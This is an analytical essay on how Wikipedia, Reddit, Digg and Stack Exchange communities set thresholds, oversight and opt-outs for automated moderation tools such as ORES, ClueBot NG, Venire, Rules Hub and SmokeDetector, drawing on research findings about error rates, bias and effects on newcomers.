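Communities may be more willing to accept a tool if members can opt out. Dutch Wikipedians at first strongly opposed a model that would rate the quality of articles because they thought an algorithm could not measure what they cared about. They approved a trial after learning that the model would use their own quality scale and that only editors who wanted its ratings would see them.

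### When a bot may revert

*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter ORES setting meant for bots, under which a bot should automatically discard an edit only if the edit's probability of being non-damaging is below 5.5%.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the bot acts only if the damaging score is above 94.5%. The bot would revert the balaclava edit if it scored 97%, but it would leave an edit that scored 90% for a patroller. Under the rule described earlier, this threshold suits a community that considers a wrongful revert about 18 times as bad as asking a patroller to look.

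Kinkeldey and colleagues report that 35% of the edits that scored above 0.5 were damaging. If ORES scores were accurate probabilities, more than half would have been. The share of the bot's reverts that are wrong could therefore be higher than the 5.5% maximum that its scores imply, so the bot's setting, too, needs checking against a sample of real edits.

Spanish Wikipedia had a bot, PatruBOT, whose threshold was far too low. A volunteer developer built it soon after ORES introduced a model for Spanish that predicts whether an edit is damaging, and it reverted every new edit that scored above the threshold. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES didn't like their edits, and the team could not understand the complaints until someone told them about the bot. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model's precision was 25% at its default settings,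 so three out of four of the bot's reverts were wrong.

Spanish Wikipedians collected examples of the bot's mistakes on a wiki page and agreed that it should stop until someone fixed it. They could judge the reverted edits themselves without understanding machine learning. An administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, then blocked the bot's account.

Accounts differ on how well this worked. Halfaker and Geiger write that the administrator stopped the bot quickly and without the Foundation's help. Smith and colleagues write that it ran for weeks and that the community could not turn it off. The disagreement is odd, since Halfaker co-wrote both papers and told Smith's team about the bot. Perhaps blocking the account was quick but agreeing to do it took weeks. If so, it would have been better to pause the bot before discussing it, because it kept reverting good edits during the discussion.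 SeroBOT, which used a higher threshold, replaced it in 2018.

A committee of volunteers, not Foundation staff, reviews bots on English Wikipedia before they start. The committee, called the Bot Approvals Group, decides which bots may edit and what they may do. It can also shut down a bot that acts against the community's consensus.

ClueBot NG, English Wikipedia's best-known anti-vandalism bot, went through this process in 2010. Kinkeldey and colleagues explain that it first sorts edits with Bayesian classifiers, which estimate from past examples how likely an edit is to be vandalism. A neural network then produces the final probability. The bot doesn't use ORES.

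The volunteers who run ClueBot NG set its threshold based on the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. The bot's Wikipedia user page has listed a limit of 0.1%, or one wrongful revert for every 1,000 acceptable edits, at which the bot catches about 40% of vandalism. Under an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. The operators chose to leave more vandalism to patrollers in return for fewer wrongful reverts.

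Even an error rate of 0.1% can produce many wrong reverts, because most edits are good. Suppose that 5,000 of 142,000 daily edits are vandalism. The bot would correctly revert about 2,000 of them and wrongly revert up to 137 of the other 137,000 edits. It could therefore meet its target even if about one in sixteen of its reverts were a mistake.

After ClueBot NG reverts an edit, it leaves a message on the editor's talk page with a link for reporting a mistake and a note that editors who think the revert was wrong can make the edit again. This remedy is better than many platforms offer, but it depends on the editor reading the message and caring enough to respond, so someone who fixed a single date and never came back would not report anything. Any administrator can also stop the bot by blocking its account.

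*ORES-Inspect* (2024) describes a tool for finding ORES's mistakes without waiting for complaints. It uses 35.6 million edits made to English Wikipedia in 2019 and the scores that ORES gave them at the time. The tool selects edits that ORES predicted were damaging but nobody reverted within a year, and edits that ORES predicted were fine but someone reverted. Volunteers then inspect and label these edits, which gives an estimate of how often ORES was wrong about a particular kind of page or editor.

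This method finds errors efficiently, but only where ORES and the patrollers disagreed. If ORES marked a good edit as damaging and a patroller reverted it because of the mark, the edit would be in neither group. These may be the most important errors to find, since the software helped cause them.

### The models that replaced ORES

The Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a newer platform for its machine-learning models. Trokhymovych and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Foundation, tested one of the new models on Lift Wing. Their single model covers 47 languages, whereas ORES had a separate model for each language. It uses a language model to interpret the words an edit adds, removes or changes, so it doesn't need a hand-written list of bad words for each language.

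ORES estimated whether an edit was damaging, partly from volunteers' labels. Its successor uses millions of past edits to estimate whether someone will revert an edit. This makes it much easier to add a language, but volunteers no longer have to discuss what counts as damage before engineers build a model. If patrollers have been unfair to some editors, the model can learn to predict the same treatment for them.

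Reverts are an imperfect measure of quality. Tran and colleagues examined 11,363 edits made to English Wikipedia through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, despite Wikipedia's ban on it. Other editors reverted these edits more often than those of comparison groups, but by other measures their quality was similar to that of edits by other unregistered users and by people making their first edit with an account.

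Trokhymovych and colleagues trained the new model on edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on edits from the following week. Given a pair of edits, only one of which was later reverted, the best version ranked the reverted edit higher 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES. The improvement was larger for edits by unregistered users, from 70% to 79%. With a threshold that caught three quarters of reverted edits, the share of flagged edits that were in fact reverted rose from 22% to 28%.

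They also measured bias. In the test data, patrollers reverted edits by unregistered users at 7.9 times the rate for registered users. ORES marked edits by unregistered users at 20 times the rate, and the new model at 9.5 times. The new model is a big improvement if 7.9 is the right target, but that ratio includes any bias in the patrollers' own decisions.

Versions that ignored who made the edit and learned only from unregistered users' edits lowered the ratio to about 2, but they were less accurate than ORES across all users, with a precision of about 15% at the same recall. A community that prefers such a version would have to accept more work for its patrollers, and this seems like a choice for the community rather than the engineers.

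Automoderator, another Foundation project, uses the newer revert-risk models to revert edits automatically. Small communities have often lacked a volunteer who could build and maintain a bot like ClueBot NG, and Automoderator gives them a ready-made alternative. Turkish Wikipedia was the first to use it, in 2024, and Indonesian Wikipedia was among those that followed.

Each community decides whether to turn Automoderator on and how cautious it should be. Local administrators choose from a few preset levels on a settings page, so they don't have to interpret a number like 0.945. They can also decide whether the software leaves a message for the editor and where editors should report mistakes, and they can switch the software off themselves. But the Foundation builds the model and decides what each level means, so it has more influence over Automoderator's reverts than over those of a volunteer-run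 bot.

### What a flag does to a patroller's decision

Bots make only some of the reverts. Even when a patroller has the final say, a flag can strongly affect what the patroller does. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured this effect on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied the coloured flags on Recent Changes, which depended on ORES scores. A yellow flag meant "maybe damaging", orange meant "likely damaging" and red meant "very likely damaging". If the yellow threshold is 0.30, an edit that scores 0.301 gets a flag and one that scores 0.299 does not, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore probably due to the flag. They applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to edits that scored within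 0.03 of a threshold and counted reverts within 48 hours.

The estimated chance of a revert on English Wikipedia rose from about 6% to 17% at the yellow threshold, from about 25% to 47% at the orange one, and from about 73% to 80% at the red one. Around the orange threshold, more than 20 in every 100 edits were reverted only because they were flagged.

Unregistered editors were already under suspicion, because patrollers can see from the list that they have no account. The flags made less difference to them than to registered editors at the two lower thresholds:

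| Threshold | Unregistered: without flag | Unregistered: with flag | Registered: without flag | Registered: with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the orange threshold, the gap between the two groups shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. TeBlunthuis and colleagues interpret this as a gain in fairness, since patrollers had been overlooking bad edits by people with accounts. But the flags made treatment more equal by increasing reverts for both groups, so an unregistered editor with a flagged edit was still worse off than one without a flag.

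The result did not hold at the red threshold, where the effect was slightly stronger for unregistered editors. Some editions also had bots that reverted edits at that threshold, so patrollers may not have caused the whole jump. Among registered editors, a missing user page is another sign of inexperience, and the yellow flag widened the gap between editors with and without one. The chance of a revert rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

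The extra reverts could mean that flags helped patrollers find damage they would have missed, or that patrollers trusted the flags too much (automation bias). To tell which, TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked at how often a third editor undid the revert. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell slightly, from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. They found no clear change for editors without user pages.

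This is mildly reassuring, but as with AutoModerator's removals on Reddit, a low rate of reversals may partly reflect how few people check.

### What editors want from these tools

Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied tools based on ORES. They identified five values that the groups shared: the tools should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave the final decision to people, support different ways of working, encourage a wide range of editors, and help people and algorithms earn the community's trust.

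Leaving the final decision to people still allowed for bots. One developer would accept a very accurate bot as long as someone had a "stop" button. Editors were also happy for a patrolling tool to mark too many edits rather than too few, because they expected a person to check them. That expectation looks optimistic given the flagging study, in which a flag itself made a revert much more likely.

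A product manager at the Foundation argued that new editors should know when an algorithm has reverted them, that the algorithm makes mistakes, and how to contact a person about it. ClueBot NG's messages provide some of this information. But when a patroller reverts an edit flagged on Recent Changes, the revert appears under the patroller's name, so the editor can't tell that software suggested it.

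The five values can conflict. Halfaker decided that ORES should not consider earlier warnings to an editor, which he compared to a rap sheet. He estimated that this almost doubled the number of edits patrollers had to review, and said the decision still bothered him, though he thought it was right. A patroller might reasonably have preferred the opposite, but Halfaker, an engineer, made the decision for all of them.

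When Smith's team posted a draft on a Wikipedia discussion page, editors agreed with the five values and said that human authority was absolutely critical. But the researchers found newcomers hard to recruit and interviewed few of them. People who gave up after their first reverted edit were even less likely to take part, although they have the most reason to object to these tools.

### The effect on newcomers

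Critics have long argued that Wikipedia's defences against vandalism drive away people who would have become good editors. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Halfaker, Geiger and two colleagues, is a well-known version of this argument. Halfaker and Geiger later summarised this research, writing that Wikipedia's popularity grew exponentially between 2005 and 2007 and that volunteers responded with tools that used machine predictions and standard warning messages. By their account, newcomers who might once have heard from a helpful person got an impersonal warning instead, and the number of editors began to decline steadily.

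Several findings support parts of this account. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite studies in which newcomers were less likely to continue after a sanction, especially if nobody explained it clearly. They add that many edits with yellow flags come from well-meaning newcomers, and those flags roughly tripled the chance of a revert. The design of patrolling tools can make this worse. Huggle, a popular program for reviewing edits, had no button for fixing a page, so patrollers often reverted edits that needed only a small correction.

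The evidence that automation caused the decline is weaker. The tools, warnings and stricter attitudes arrived during the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare reverts before and after the introduction of ORES, but the numbers varied too much over time to measure a change. Also, some of the people who leave after a revert are vandals, and the community wants them to leave.

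Reverts can also teach newcomers something, though this only helps those who stay. Halfaker and two other colleagues found in 2011 that editors made better contributions after their work was reverted.

The charge seems stronger against tools that encourage hasty human reverts than against cautious bots. A bot that acts only on edits scoring above 94.5% should rarely revert an honest mistake, provided someone has checked its actual error rate. A patrolling tool with a threshold of 0.3 flags thousands of good edits a day, many of them clumsy first attempts, for volunteers who are looking for vandals.

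Abandoning the tools would not necessarily help newcomers, because communities short of patrollers have sometimes restricted who can contribute. English Wikipedia stopped new editors from creating articles directly, partly to reduce the workload, and Portuguese Wikipedia no longer allows edits without an account. Research that TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite found that requiring accounts on wikis led to fewer reverted edits but also fewer good ones.

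The same models can also help newcomers. Sage Ross of the Wiki Education Foundation, which supports students who edit Wikipedia for their courses, built a tool that used ORES to rate a student's draft. It then checked how the rating would change if the draft had one more citation, image or heading, and suggested whichever addition would raise the rating most. Patrollers can likewise use the good-faith model to find people who need advice rather than a warning.

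A volunteer developer whom Smith and colleagues interviewed suggested waiting before reverting edits that seem well meant. A formatting error might then stay on a page for an hour or even a day, which he thought was "maybe not so bad" compared with telling new editors within seconds that their work was gone. The delay would be much harder to justify for a false claim about a living person. A community could set a longer delay for edits that score high on good faith and let bots keep removing obvious abuse immediately.

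## Reddit and Digg: volunteer moderators with AI tools

Reddit also relies on volunteers to decide what moderation software may do, but they decide separately in more than 100,000 communities. The company itself does far more enforcement than the Wikimedia Foundation does.

### Who has authority on Reddit

Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce a content policy for the whole site and a code of conduct for moderators. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) explains that each subreddit's moderators write and enforce their own rules within those limits. Members vote posts and comments up or down, which changes how prominently they appear. The votes on a user's contributions add up to a score called karma. Votes and reports don't normally remove anything by themselves. Users appeal a removal to the team that made it.

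In September 2025, Reddit announced that nobody could moderate more than five subreddits with over 100,000 monthly visitors. Harding (2025) reports in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* that the company expected the limit to affect 0.1% of active moderators and said it would bring in more diverse perspectives. Moderators who spoke to Harding disagreed. According to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, the company planned to start removing moderators who were still over the limit in March 2026, beginning with the communities where they were least active.

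Reddit does some enforcement without its volunteer moderators. According to the company's own figures for 2026, reported in Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, its automated systems catch about 25,000 posts and comments a day and revoke close to two million fake votes. Reddit uses language models to look for suspicious behaviour from the moment someone creates an account.

### Two AutoModerator rules

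AutoModerator follows rules that a subreddit's moderators write on a settings page. Suppose a woodworking forum bans advertising and often gets spam from new accounts. Its moderators might write these two rules:

```yaml
type: submission
title+body (includes-word): ["promo code", "discount code"]
action: remove
action_reason: "Advertising"
comment: "We removed this post because it contains a promotional code."
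---
type: submission
author:
    account_age: "< 7 days"
    combined_karma: "< 10"
action: report
action_reason: "New account, please check"
```

The first rule removes any post with either phrase in its title or text and leaves the author a comment explaining why. This is automatic execution. The removal appears in the moderation log but not in the queue, so moderators may not notice a mistake unless the author complains.

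The second rule covers authors whose accounts are less than a week old and have less than 10 karma. Their posts stay up, but AutoModerator adds them to the queue for a moderator to check. If the moderators changed *report* to *filter*, AutoModerator would hide each post until one of them approved it. A slow queue would then delay posts from honest newcomers, whereas under the current rule it leaves bad posts visible to readers for longer.

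The setting *includes-word* matches only whole words, whereas *includes* matches the same letters anywhere, so *includes* can cause false positives like the one for "entrenched".

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe a subreddit where the first rule would cause trouble. The subreddit bans self-promotion but lets members share their own projects on "Promo Friday". They studied 13 communities on Reddit and four other platforms, and all 13 had a time or place where moderators relaxed the written rules. Moderators can add exceptions to AutoModerator, but only for customs they remember to write down.

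### Crossmod: learning from other communities

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and three colleagues presented Crossmod in 2019 as a way to use moderators' past decisions instead of lists of words. They trained a separate model for each of 100 large subreddits, using comments that moderators there had removed. Each model predicted whether its subreddit would remove a new comment, and Crossmod counted how many predicted removal.

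A subreddit could therefore use Crossmod without any training data of its own. Its moderators chose how many models had to agree, and whether Crossmod should then report the comment to them or remove it. This threshold is easy to explain to members because it means roughly that "85 of 100 communities would probably remove this". But those communities' judgments may be a poor guide for a subreddit with different norms, such as one for crude jokes.

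Chandrasekharan's team tested Crossmod in a simulation using comments from two subreddits with more than ten million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed comments that Crossmod had scored, and it predicted which ones they would remove with 86% overall accuracy. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, although 98.3% of those comments were still online.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators judged comments that had already been through moderation. Their decisions differed from the actual outcomes in 26% and 28% of cases. Perhaps the subreddits' moderators had never seen most of these comments, but people may also be stricter in a study than in a real queue.

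Crossmod's moderators chose when to trust the models by setting how much the models had to agree. In a later approach, conditional delegation, people specify the kinds of content a model may handle alone (*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, 2022).

### Venire: sending disputed cases to a panel

AutoModerator and Crossmod both treat a subreddit's moderators as though they all agreed. But moderators sometimes disagree, so whether a comment stays up can depend on which volunteer reviews it. In the two studies that Koshy and colleagues cite, moderators who judged the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in one large subreddit and 23% in another.

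Venire is a prototype designed to find these cases before a single moderator decides them. Given a comment and a moderator's identity, its model predicts whether that moderator would remove the comment. Repeating this for everyone on the team produces a predicted vote.

If a share m of the team would remove the comment, the chance that two randomly chosen moderators would disagree is about 2m(1 − m). This is 0.18 for a predicted split of 90% to 10% and 0.42 for a split of 70% to 30%, with a maximum of 0.5. Koshy and colleagues predict individual votes because a subreddit's log usually contains only one moderator's decision on each case, which leaves few recorded disagreements for a model to learn from.

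A moderator can send any case to a panel. The case then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Any member of the team can vote, but can see earlier votes only after casting their own. A community could write this voting procedure in PolicyKit, but would still have to choose which cases to put to a vote.

Venire recommends a panel if it predicts that neither removing nor approving the comment would get the support of 70% of the team. A moderator who declines to start a panel may see a warning, either because Venire predicts this kind of split or because it predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the moderator's decision. The moderator can ignore the warning. Venire never recommends removing or approving a comment, though showing how each moderator would probably vote comes close to doing so.

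#### Interviews with moderators

Koshy and colleagues first interviewed eight moderators and showed them mock-ups. Six wanted their team's decisions to be consistent. One moderated r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and said that members of every political persuasion would take part only if they felt they were getting a fair hearing.

Five of the eight moderators thought disagreements were rare. Some had small teams and simple rules, so they may have been right. But the r/ChangeMyView moderator pointed out that the rest of the team hardly ever finds out about a decision.

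Five also worried about the extra work, and three about delay. One said that if an answer took three days, the post would be gone anyway. Another suggested panels for appeals, so the first moderator could act at once and the author would still get a second hearing. A moderator with a full-time job and a child doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort. That doubt seems reasonable for a gardening forum, but less so for a forum where people argue about abortion.

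#### Tests of the predictions

The second study used two sets of comments. One was an existing collection of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. For the other, 34 paid participants applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility to comments from that subreddit. Each training comment in this set had only one rating, as in a real moderation log.

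| | Toxicity ratings | r/ChangeMyView rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comments used for training | about 80,700 | 3,280 |
| Accuracy in predicting one person's decision | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether people would be divided | 70% | 62% |
| Share of cases that needed a panel | just over 30% | about 60% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which one randomly chosen rater decided each case unless Venire sent it to a panel. In panel cases, a second rater also gave an opinion, and a third broke any tie. Koshy and colleagues measured how many cases had to go to a panel for the decisions to match the majority view about as often as they would if every case went to one.

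For a queue of 100 cases, 30 panels would add 30 to 60 votes, and 60 panels would add 60 to 120. The 60-panel result is more relevant to most subreddits, and it could more than double the work.

The accuracy figures for predicting disagreement are also weaker than they look. In the toxicity data, people were divided over about 30% of comments, so a program that always predicted agreement would have been right about 70% of the time. The published precision and recall for the second set imply that people were divided over about 39% of comments, so the same program would have scored about 61%. Venire's model scored 62%, and so did people who tried to predict the disagreements themselves. The model still ranked comments better than chance, enough to make its panels more useful than random ones, but moderators can't rely on it to determine whether a particular case is controversial.

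Venire's most effective method compared the first moderator's decision with the predicted majority and sent the case to a panel if they conflicted. In the toxicity data, choosing the cases with the highest predicted disagreement instead barely improved consistency. If a team is almost evenly split, a second moderator is about as likely to hold the minority view as the majority one, so another vote settles little. Panels on those cases can still show the team that its rule is unclear, but the moderators would have to discuss the rule as well as vote.

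#### Moderators using Venire

In the third study, six moderators, five of whom had taken part in the interviews, pretended to be new to r/ChangeMyView. They spent about 20 minutes working through real comments from its queue. Koshy and colleagues had retrained the model on 3,369 decisions by the subreddit's actual moderators, and it was 75% accurate on the test comments.

All six started panels when they were unsure. One hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, since only some people would take that as an insult. Five said the predictions affected whether they started a panel, most often because the model disagreed with them. Four used the model as a "gut check" and skipped the panel if it agreed with them.

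Koshy and colleagues conclude that the moderators were still using their own judgement, though they acknowledge that people can be biased without noticing. One participant's account gives more reason for concern: when unsure about a case where the model's prediction was fairly confident, this moderator would probably follow the prediction instead of starting a panel. The prediction would then in effect determine the outcome, but the log would record a human decision. If the team later retrained the model on that log, the model would learn partly from its own predictions.

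Five of the six found Venire helpful for learning an unfamiliar community's rules. That is encouraging, but nobody in the study worked with its panels for as long as a month, and no subreddit's members saw the results.

### When the rules become a prompt

Venire learns a community's standards from past cases. A language model can work from the written rules instead. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model made for this purpose. It takes a written policy and a post, and returns a label with an explanation.

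Written rules leave out much of what moderators know. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that two subreddits may both tell members to be civil but remove different comments. In one case that Abonizio and colleagues observed, a user in a subreddit about gender and identity told a long personal story that included the words "I'm a real woman". A moderator found from the user's history that they were active in anti-trans communities, and removed the comment as an attack on trans women. A model given only the comment and the rule against discrimination would not have had that history.

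A prompt could include the user's history, and moderators could keep adding to the rules. Neumann and colleagues worry more about the effect on moderators. When a team argues about whether "Marxist" is an insult, it is also working out what its rule against rudeness means. If a model decides the case from a prompt, that discussion may never happen. Volunteers who stop applying the rules gradually lose the knowledge needed to improve them, and members lose a way to influence how the rules develop.

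A prompt can also be harder to challenge. Moderators may keep it secret so that people can't find ways around it, and then an author won't know which instruction led to a removal. Even if the prompt is public, its effect can change when the developer updates the model, so the community's standards might shift without anyone in the community voting for the change or editing the prompt. Neumann and colleagues add that models learn from past language, while a community keeps giving words new meanings.

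Some of these problems already exist with AutoModerator. Its rules are usually hidden from members, and often only one or two people on a team can write them. A prompt in ordinary English could improve on this by letting the other moderators help set the rules.

How much deliberation a community loses probably depends on which cases it gives to the model. Moderators could let the model remove obvious spam and keep debating borderline insults themselves. But someone has to identify the borderline cases, and Venire's results suggest that this is difficult for people as well as software. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how much rewording a prompt changes a model's decisions, and this could show moderators where a rule is ambiguous.

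Google's Jigsaw unit has built a tool that scores comments against a community's own guidelines. Abonizio and colleagues, some of whom work at Jigsaw, write that early tests raised concerns about misuse. Partly for that reason, Jigsaw gave the tool to professional trust-and-safety teams rather than to volunteer moderators.

### Reddit's own AI tools

Reddit has given its volunteers a similar tool, Rules Hub, announced in August 2026. Moderators describe a rule in plain prose, and a language model judges whether a post or comment breaks it. IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* reports that chief executive Steve Huffman called AutoModerator "hard to learn, hard to maintain, and heavily dependent on brittle keyword matching".

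Moderators choose which rules the software enforces. According to Reddit's statement, quoted by Social Media Today, they also decide whether the software sends a post that matches a rule to the queue, filters it or removes it. AutoModerator offers similar choices. Moderators can preview a rule before turning it on and read logs of what it has done.

Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities before offering it to all new ones as an optional tool. The company planned a wider release later in 2026 but, according to Android Authority, did not yet consider Rules Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Those communities have the longest queues, so the volunteers who most need help will have to wait.

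Some moderators doubt that Rules Hub can replace AutoModerator. ZURB, a design company, quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. This is one moderator's experience of an early version. Reddit has said it will keep existing enforcement tools until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

Rules Hub is the most ambitious of several AI tools that Reddit offers. An older harassment filter uses a language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit removed. It marks comments in the queue as potential harassment for moderators to check. Moderators can set the filter to "low", which catches less but makes fewer mistakes, or "high". They can also list up to 15 words for it to ignore. In March 2026, Reddit added AI-suggested reasons for removals (PiunikaWeb, 2026). If moderators accept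 these suggestions without much thought, an author may receive an explanation that has little to do with why the moderator removed the post.

Post Guidance acts earlier, checking a draft against the subreddit's rules and warning the author before they publish it. Since the March update, it can also check links. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* describes a randomized experiment in 33 subreddits, which found that more posts stayed up and moderators had fewer reports to review. This is the least troubling use of automation on Reddit because authors can correct a mistake before anyone has to judge it. Reddit said in August 2026 that it was expanding the tool, according to Stuff (2026).

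With all these tools, moderators still decide what their community forbids, how much the software may do alone and whether to reverse a removal. Reddit chooses the language model and decides when to change it, so a subreddit that lets Rules Hub remove posts is responsible for results that partly depend on Reddit's engineers.

Moderators may also find it harder to use tools that Reddit didn't make. Reddit is restricting access to the public interface that outside programs use, and The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that third-party apps must move to Reddit's developer platform. Researchers who wanted to give moderators a tool like Crossmod would then have to build it on that platform, under Reddit's terms.

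### Digg's relaunch

The revived Digg tried to build a community site around AI moderation from the start. Kevin Rose founded the original Digg in 2004 as a place where users voted on links, and at its peak it had 40 million monthly users. Its owners sold it in parts in 2012. In March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian announced that they were bringing it back.

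Digg's leaders promised that AI would take over repetitive work and leave people to build communities. Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Digg’s Plan to Use AI for Community Moderation* (2025) reports that Kevin Rose bought advertisements on Reddit to ask its moderators what they found hardest, then asked an AI program for solutions.

The founders were vague about where routine work ended. In a press release, Rose described AI as a "co-pilot" for moderators. In a later interview, he said it would do "all the dirty, heavy lifting like the moderation", and Ohanian imagined it calming down a user having a terrible day and choosing a suitable punishment. Moderators argue about cases like this. Olivia Conti, a consultant who had worked at Twitch and Twitter, told the magazine that most people would not accept being calmed down by a chatbot.

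Digg opened to the public on 14 January 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Can New Digg Beat Reddit?* reports that an earlier trial attracted around 65,000 people. Digg's AI was supposed to filter spam, summarize long discussions and help moderators. Within hours of the launch, spammers arrived to exploit the site's standing with search engines, followed by large numbers of automated accounts. Digg banned thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside ones, but Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that this wasn't enough. On 13 March, chief executive Justin Mezzell announced that the company was laying off much of its staff, and the site shut down.

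Digg failed to control spam, the routine work its founders most confidently expected AI to handle. The site closed before anyone could learn whether its software was good at judging people. Bots may not have been the only cause of the closure, since Reuters reports that Digg had also failed to establish itself against larger platforms.

The bots were especially damaging because Digg used votes to decide what people saw. A moderator can remove a bad post but can't tell from the post whether its votes came from real people. Only the operator has the account data to investigate that. Mezzell said that a community platform without trustworthy votes and comments had lost its foundation.

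Digg kept a small team to rebuild the site, and Rose was due to return full-time in April. Maruccia reports in *Digg relaunch fails after two months* that the next version was to take a "reimagined" approach to bots.

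## Stack Exchange and Counter-Strike: software that casts flags and software that refers cases to players

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, lets some software vote openly, whereas the automated accounts that made Digg's votes untrustworthy posed as ordinary users. Any user with at least 15 points of reputation, earned mainly by writing posts that others vote up, can flag a post as spam. Enough flags delete the post without a moderator, so the users who flag it are raters. Since 2017, a program written by volunteers has cast some of the flags.

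### How SmokeDetector scores a post

A volunteer group called Charcoal runs the program, SmokeDetector. It scans new and edited posts across the network, about 100,000 a day by Charcoal's count, and applies a long list of tests, many of them text patterns like AutoModerator's. Each test that matches gives a "reason" for suspicion, such as a bad keyword or a link to a known spam website. SmokeDetector reports suspicious posts in chat rooms, where volunteers read them, flag the spam and record which reports were wrong.

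According to Charcoal's *Autoflagging*, those records determine the weight of each reason, which is the percentage of its past matches that turned out to be spam. A keyword whose matches were spam 97% of the time has a weight of 97. A post's score is the sum of the weights of all the reasons that match it, so it can be well over 100 and is not a probability.

Users can let Charcoal's software cast flags from their accounts. Each sets a condition with a minimum score, a minimum number of reasons and a maximum reputation for the post's author. Before accepting a condition, the software tests it on past posts. At least 99.75% of the posts it would have flagged must have been spam, in a sample of at least 1,000. (Charcoal's documents aren't consistent about this minimum, and also give it as 99.5% and 99.9%.)

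This is a demanding standard for precision, but a sample of 1,000 posts can't show very firmly that a condition meets it. A condition that made no mistakes in 1,000 posts could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%. Spammers also change their methods, so past posts may be a poor guide to new ones.

The flags have nevertheless been accurate. By early 2018, the software had flagged 29,592 posts, of which 66 were not spam, a precision of 99.8%. Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange?* (2020) gives an accuracy of 99.71% for SmokeDetector's own account on its ten busiest sites. The totals it lists, 29,187 helpful flags out of 29,403, give a lower figure of 99.3%, possibly because some flags had no verdict.

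Charcoal has pointed out that people's spam flags were right only 95.4% of the time across the network, and less often on Stack Overflow. That comparison unfairly favors the software, which flags only the posts it scores as most likely to be spam, while people also flag doubtful ones.

### How many flags software may cast

Charcoal built automatic flagging in late 2016. It first ran the system without casting any flags, then with a single volunteer's account. In early 2017, the software cast one flag on each post that met a condition. In February, it began casting up to three, using accounts it picked at random from those whose conditions the post met. Deleting a post took six flags, and Charcoal said it set the maximum at three "so that we never unilaterally nuke something".

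In 2018, Charcoal's *A machine can flag spam automatically. Can it do it better?* proposed raising the maximum to five. For a week, the group had cast a random number of flags on each suitable post and measured how long the post survived:

| Automatic flags | Human flags still needed | Posts | Average time to deletion (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 191 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 85 |
| 3 | 3 | 62 | 49 |
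| 4 | 2 | 68 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 56 | 10 |

Because the number of flags was random, the flags very probably caused the difference in time, but most of the benefit came from the first three. Going from three to five saved another 39 seconds on average and removed two of the three remaining human checks. The better argument for five flags was that they nearly eliminated long delays, which are most common on small sites where few people are around to flag anything.

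Requiring more human flags makes a wrong deletion less likely. Suppose the software wrongly flags an honest post, and 20 people see it, each with an independent 2% chance of flagging it too. If deletion takes three human flags, the chance that the post is deleted is about 0.7%. With two it is 6%, and with one it is 33%. People who think the post is fine can't vote to cancel the flags, so a larger audience makes a wrong deletion more likely.

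The human flags may not come from the site's own members either. Charcoal acknowledged that under its proposal, more posts would be deleted by Charcoal's members and software alone. It argued that this would do little harm because spam looks much the same everywhere. That seems right for loan advertisements, but less so for a programmer recommending a tool they wrote.

A community manager at the company approved Charcoal's project in advance, and every account holder had to opt in. *Spam on $SiteName is being automatically flagged* (ArtOfCode-, 2017) is a draft notice asking each site's members for their views. In 2018, Charcoal offered to turn automatic flagging off, or leave it at three flags, on any site that objected to five.

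After that discussion, Charcoal settled on four flags for posts that met a 99.9% standard. Three came from users and one from SmokeDetector's own account, which let moderators see that software had been involved. They couldn't tell this from the users' flags. Charcoal's *Community automated spam removal project updates*, a draft from later that year, announced a fifth flag for conditions with a perfect record, but the company's 2020 article still describes a maximum of four.

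### One post through the count

Suppose a new user advertises a loan company's helpline on Super User, the network's site for questions about computers. The post matches three of SmokeDetector's reasons, with weights of 98, 96 and 91, which gives it a score of 285. One volunteer's condition requires at least a score of 280 and two reasons, and an author with hardly any reputation. The post qualifies, so the software flags it from that volunteer's account, then from other accounts until it has cast the maximum number of flags.

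These flags come from different people's accounts, but they represent a single judgement, since the same score triggers all of them. How many human judgements the deletion also needs has changed several times:

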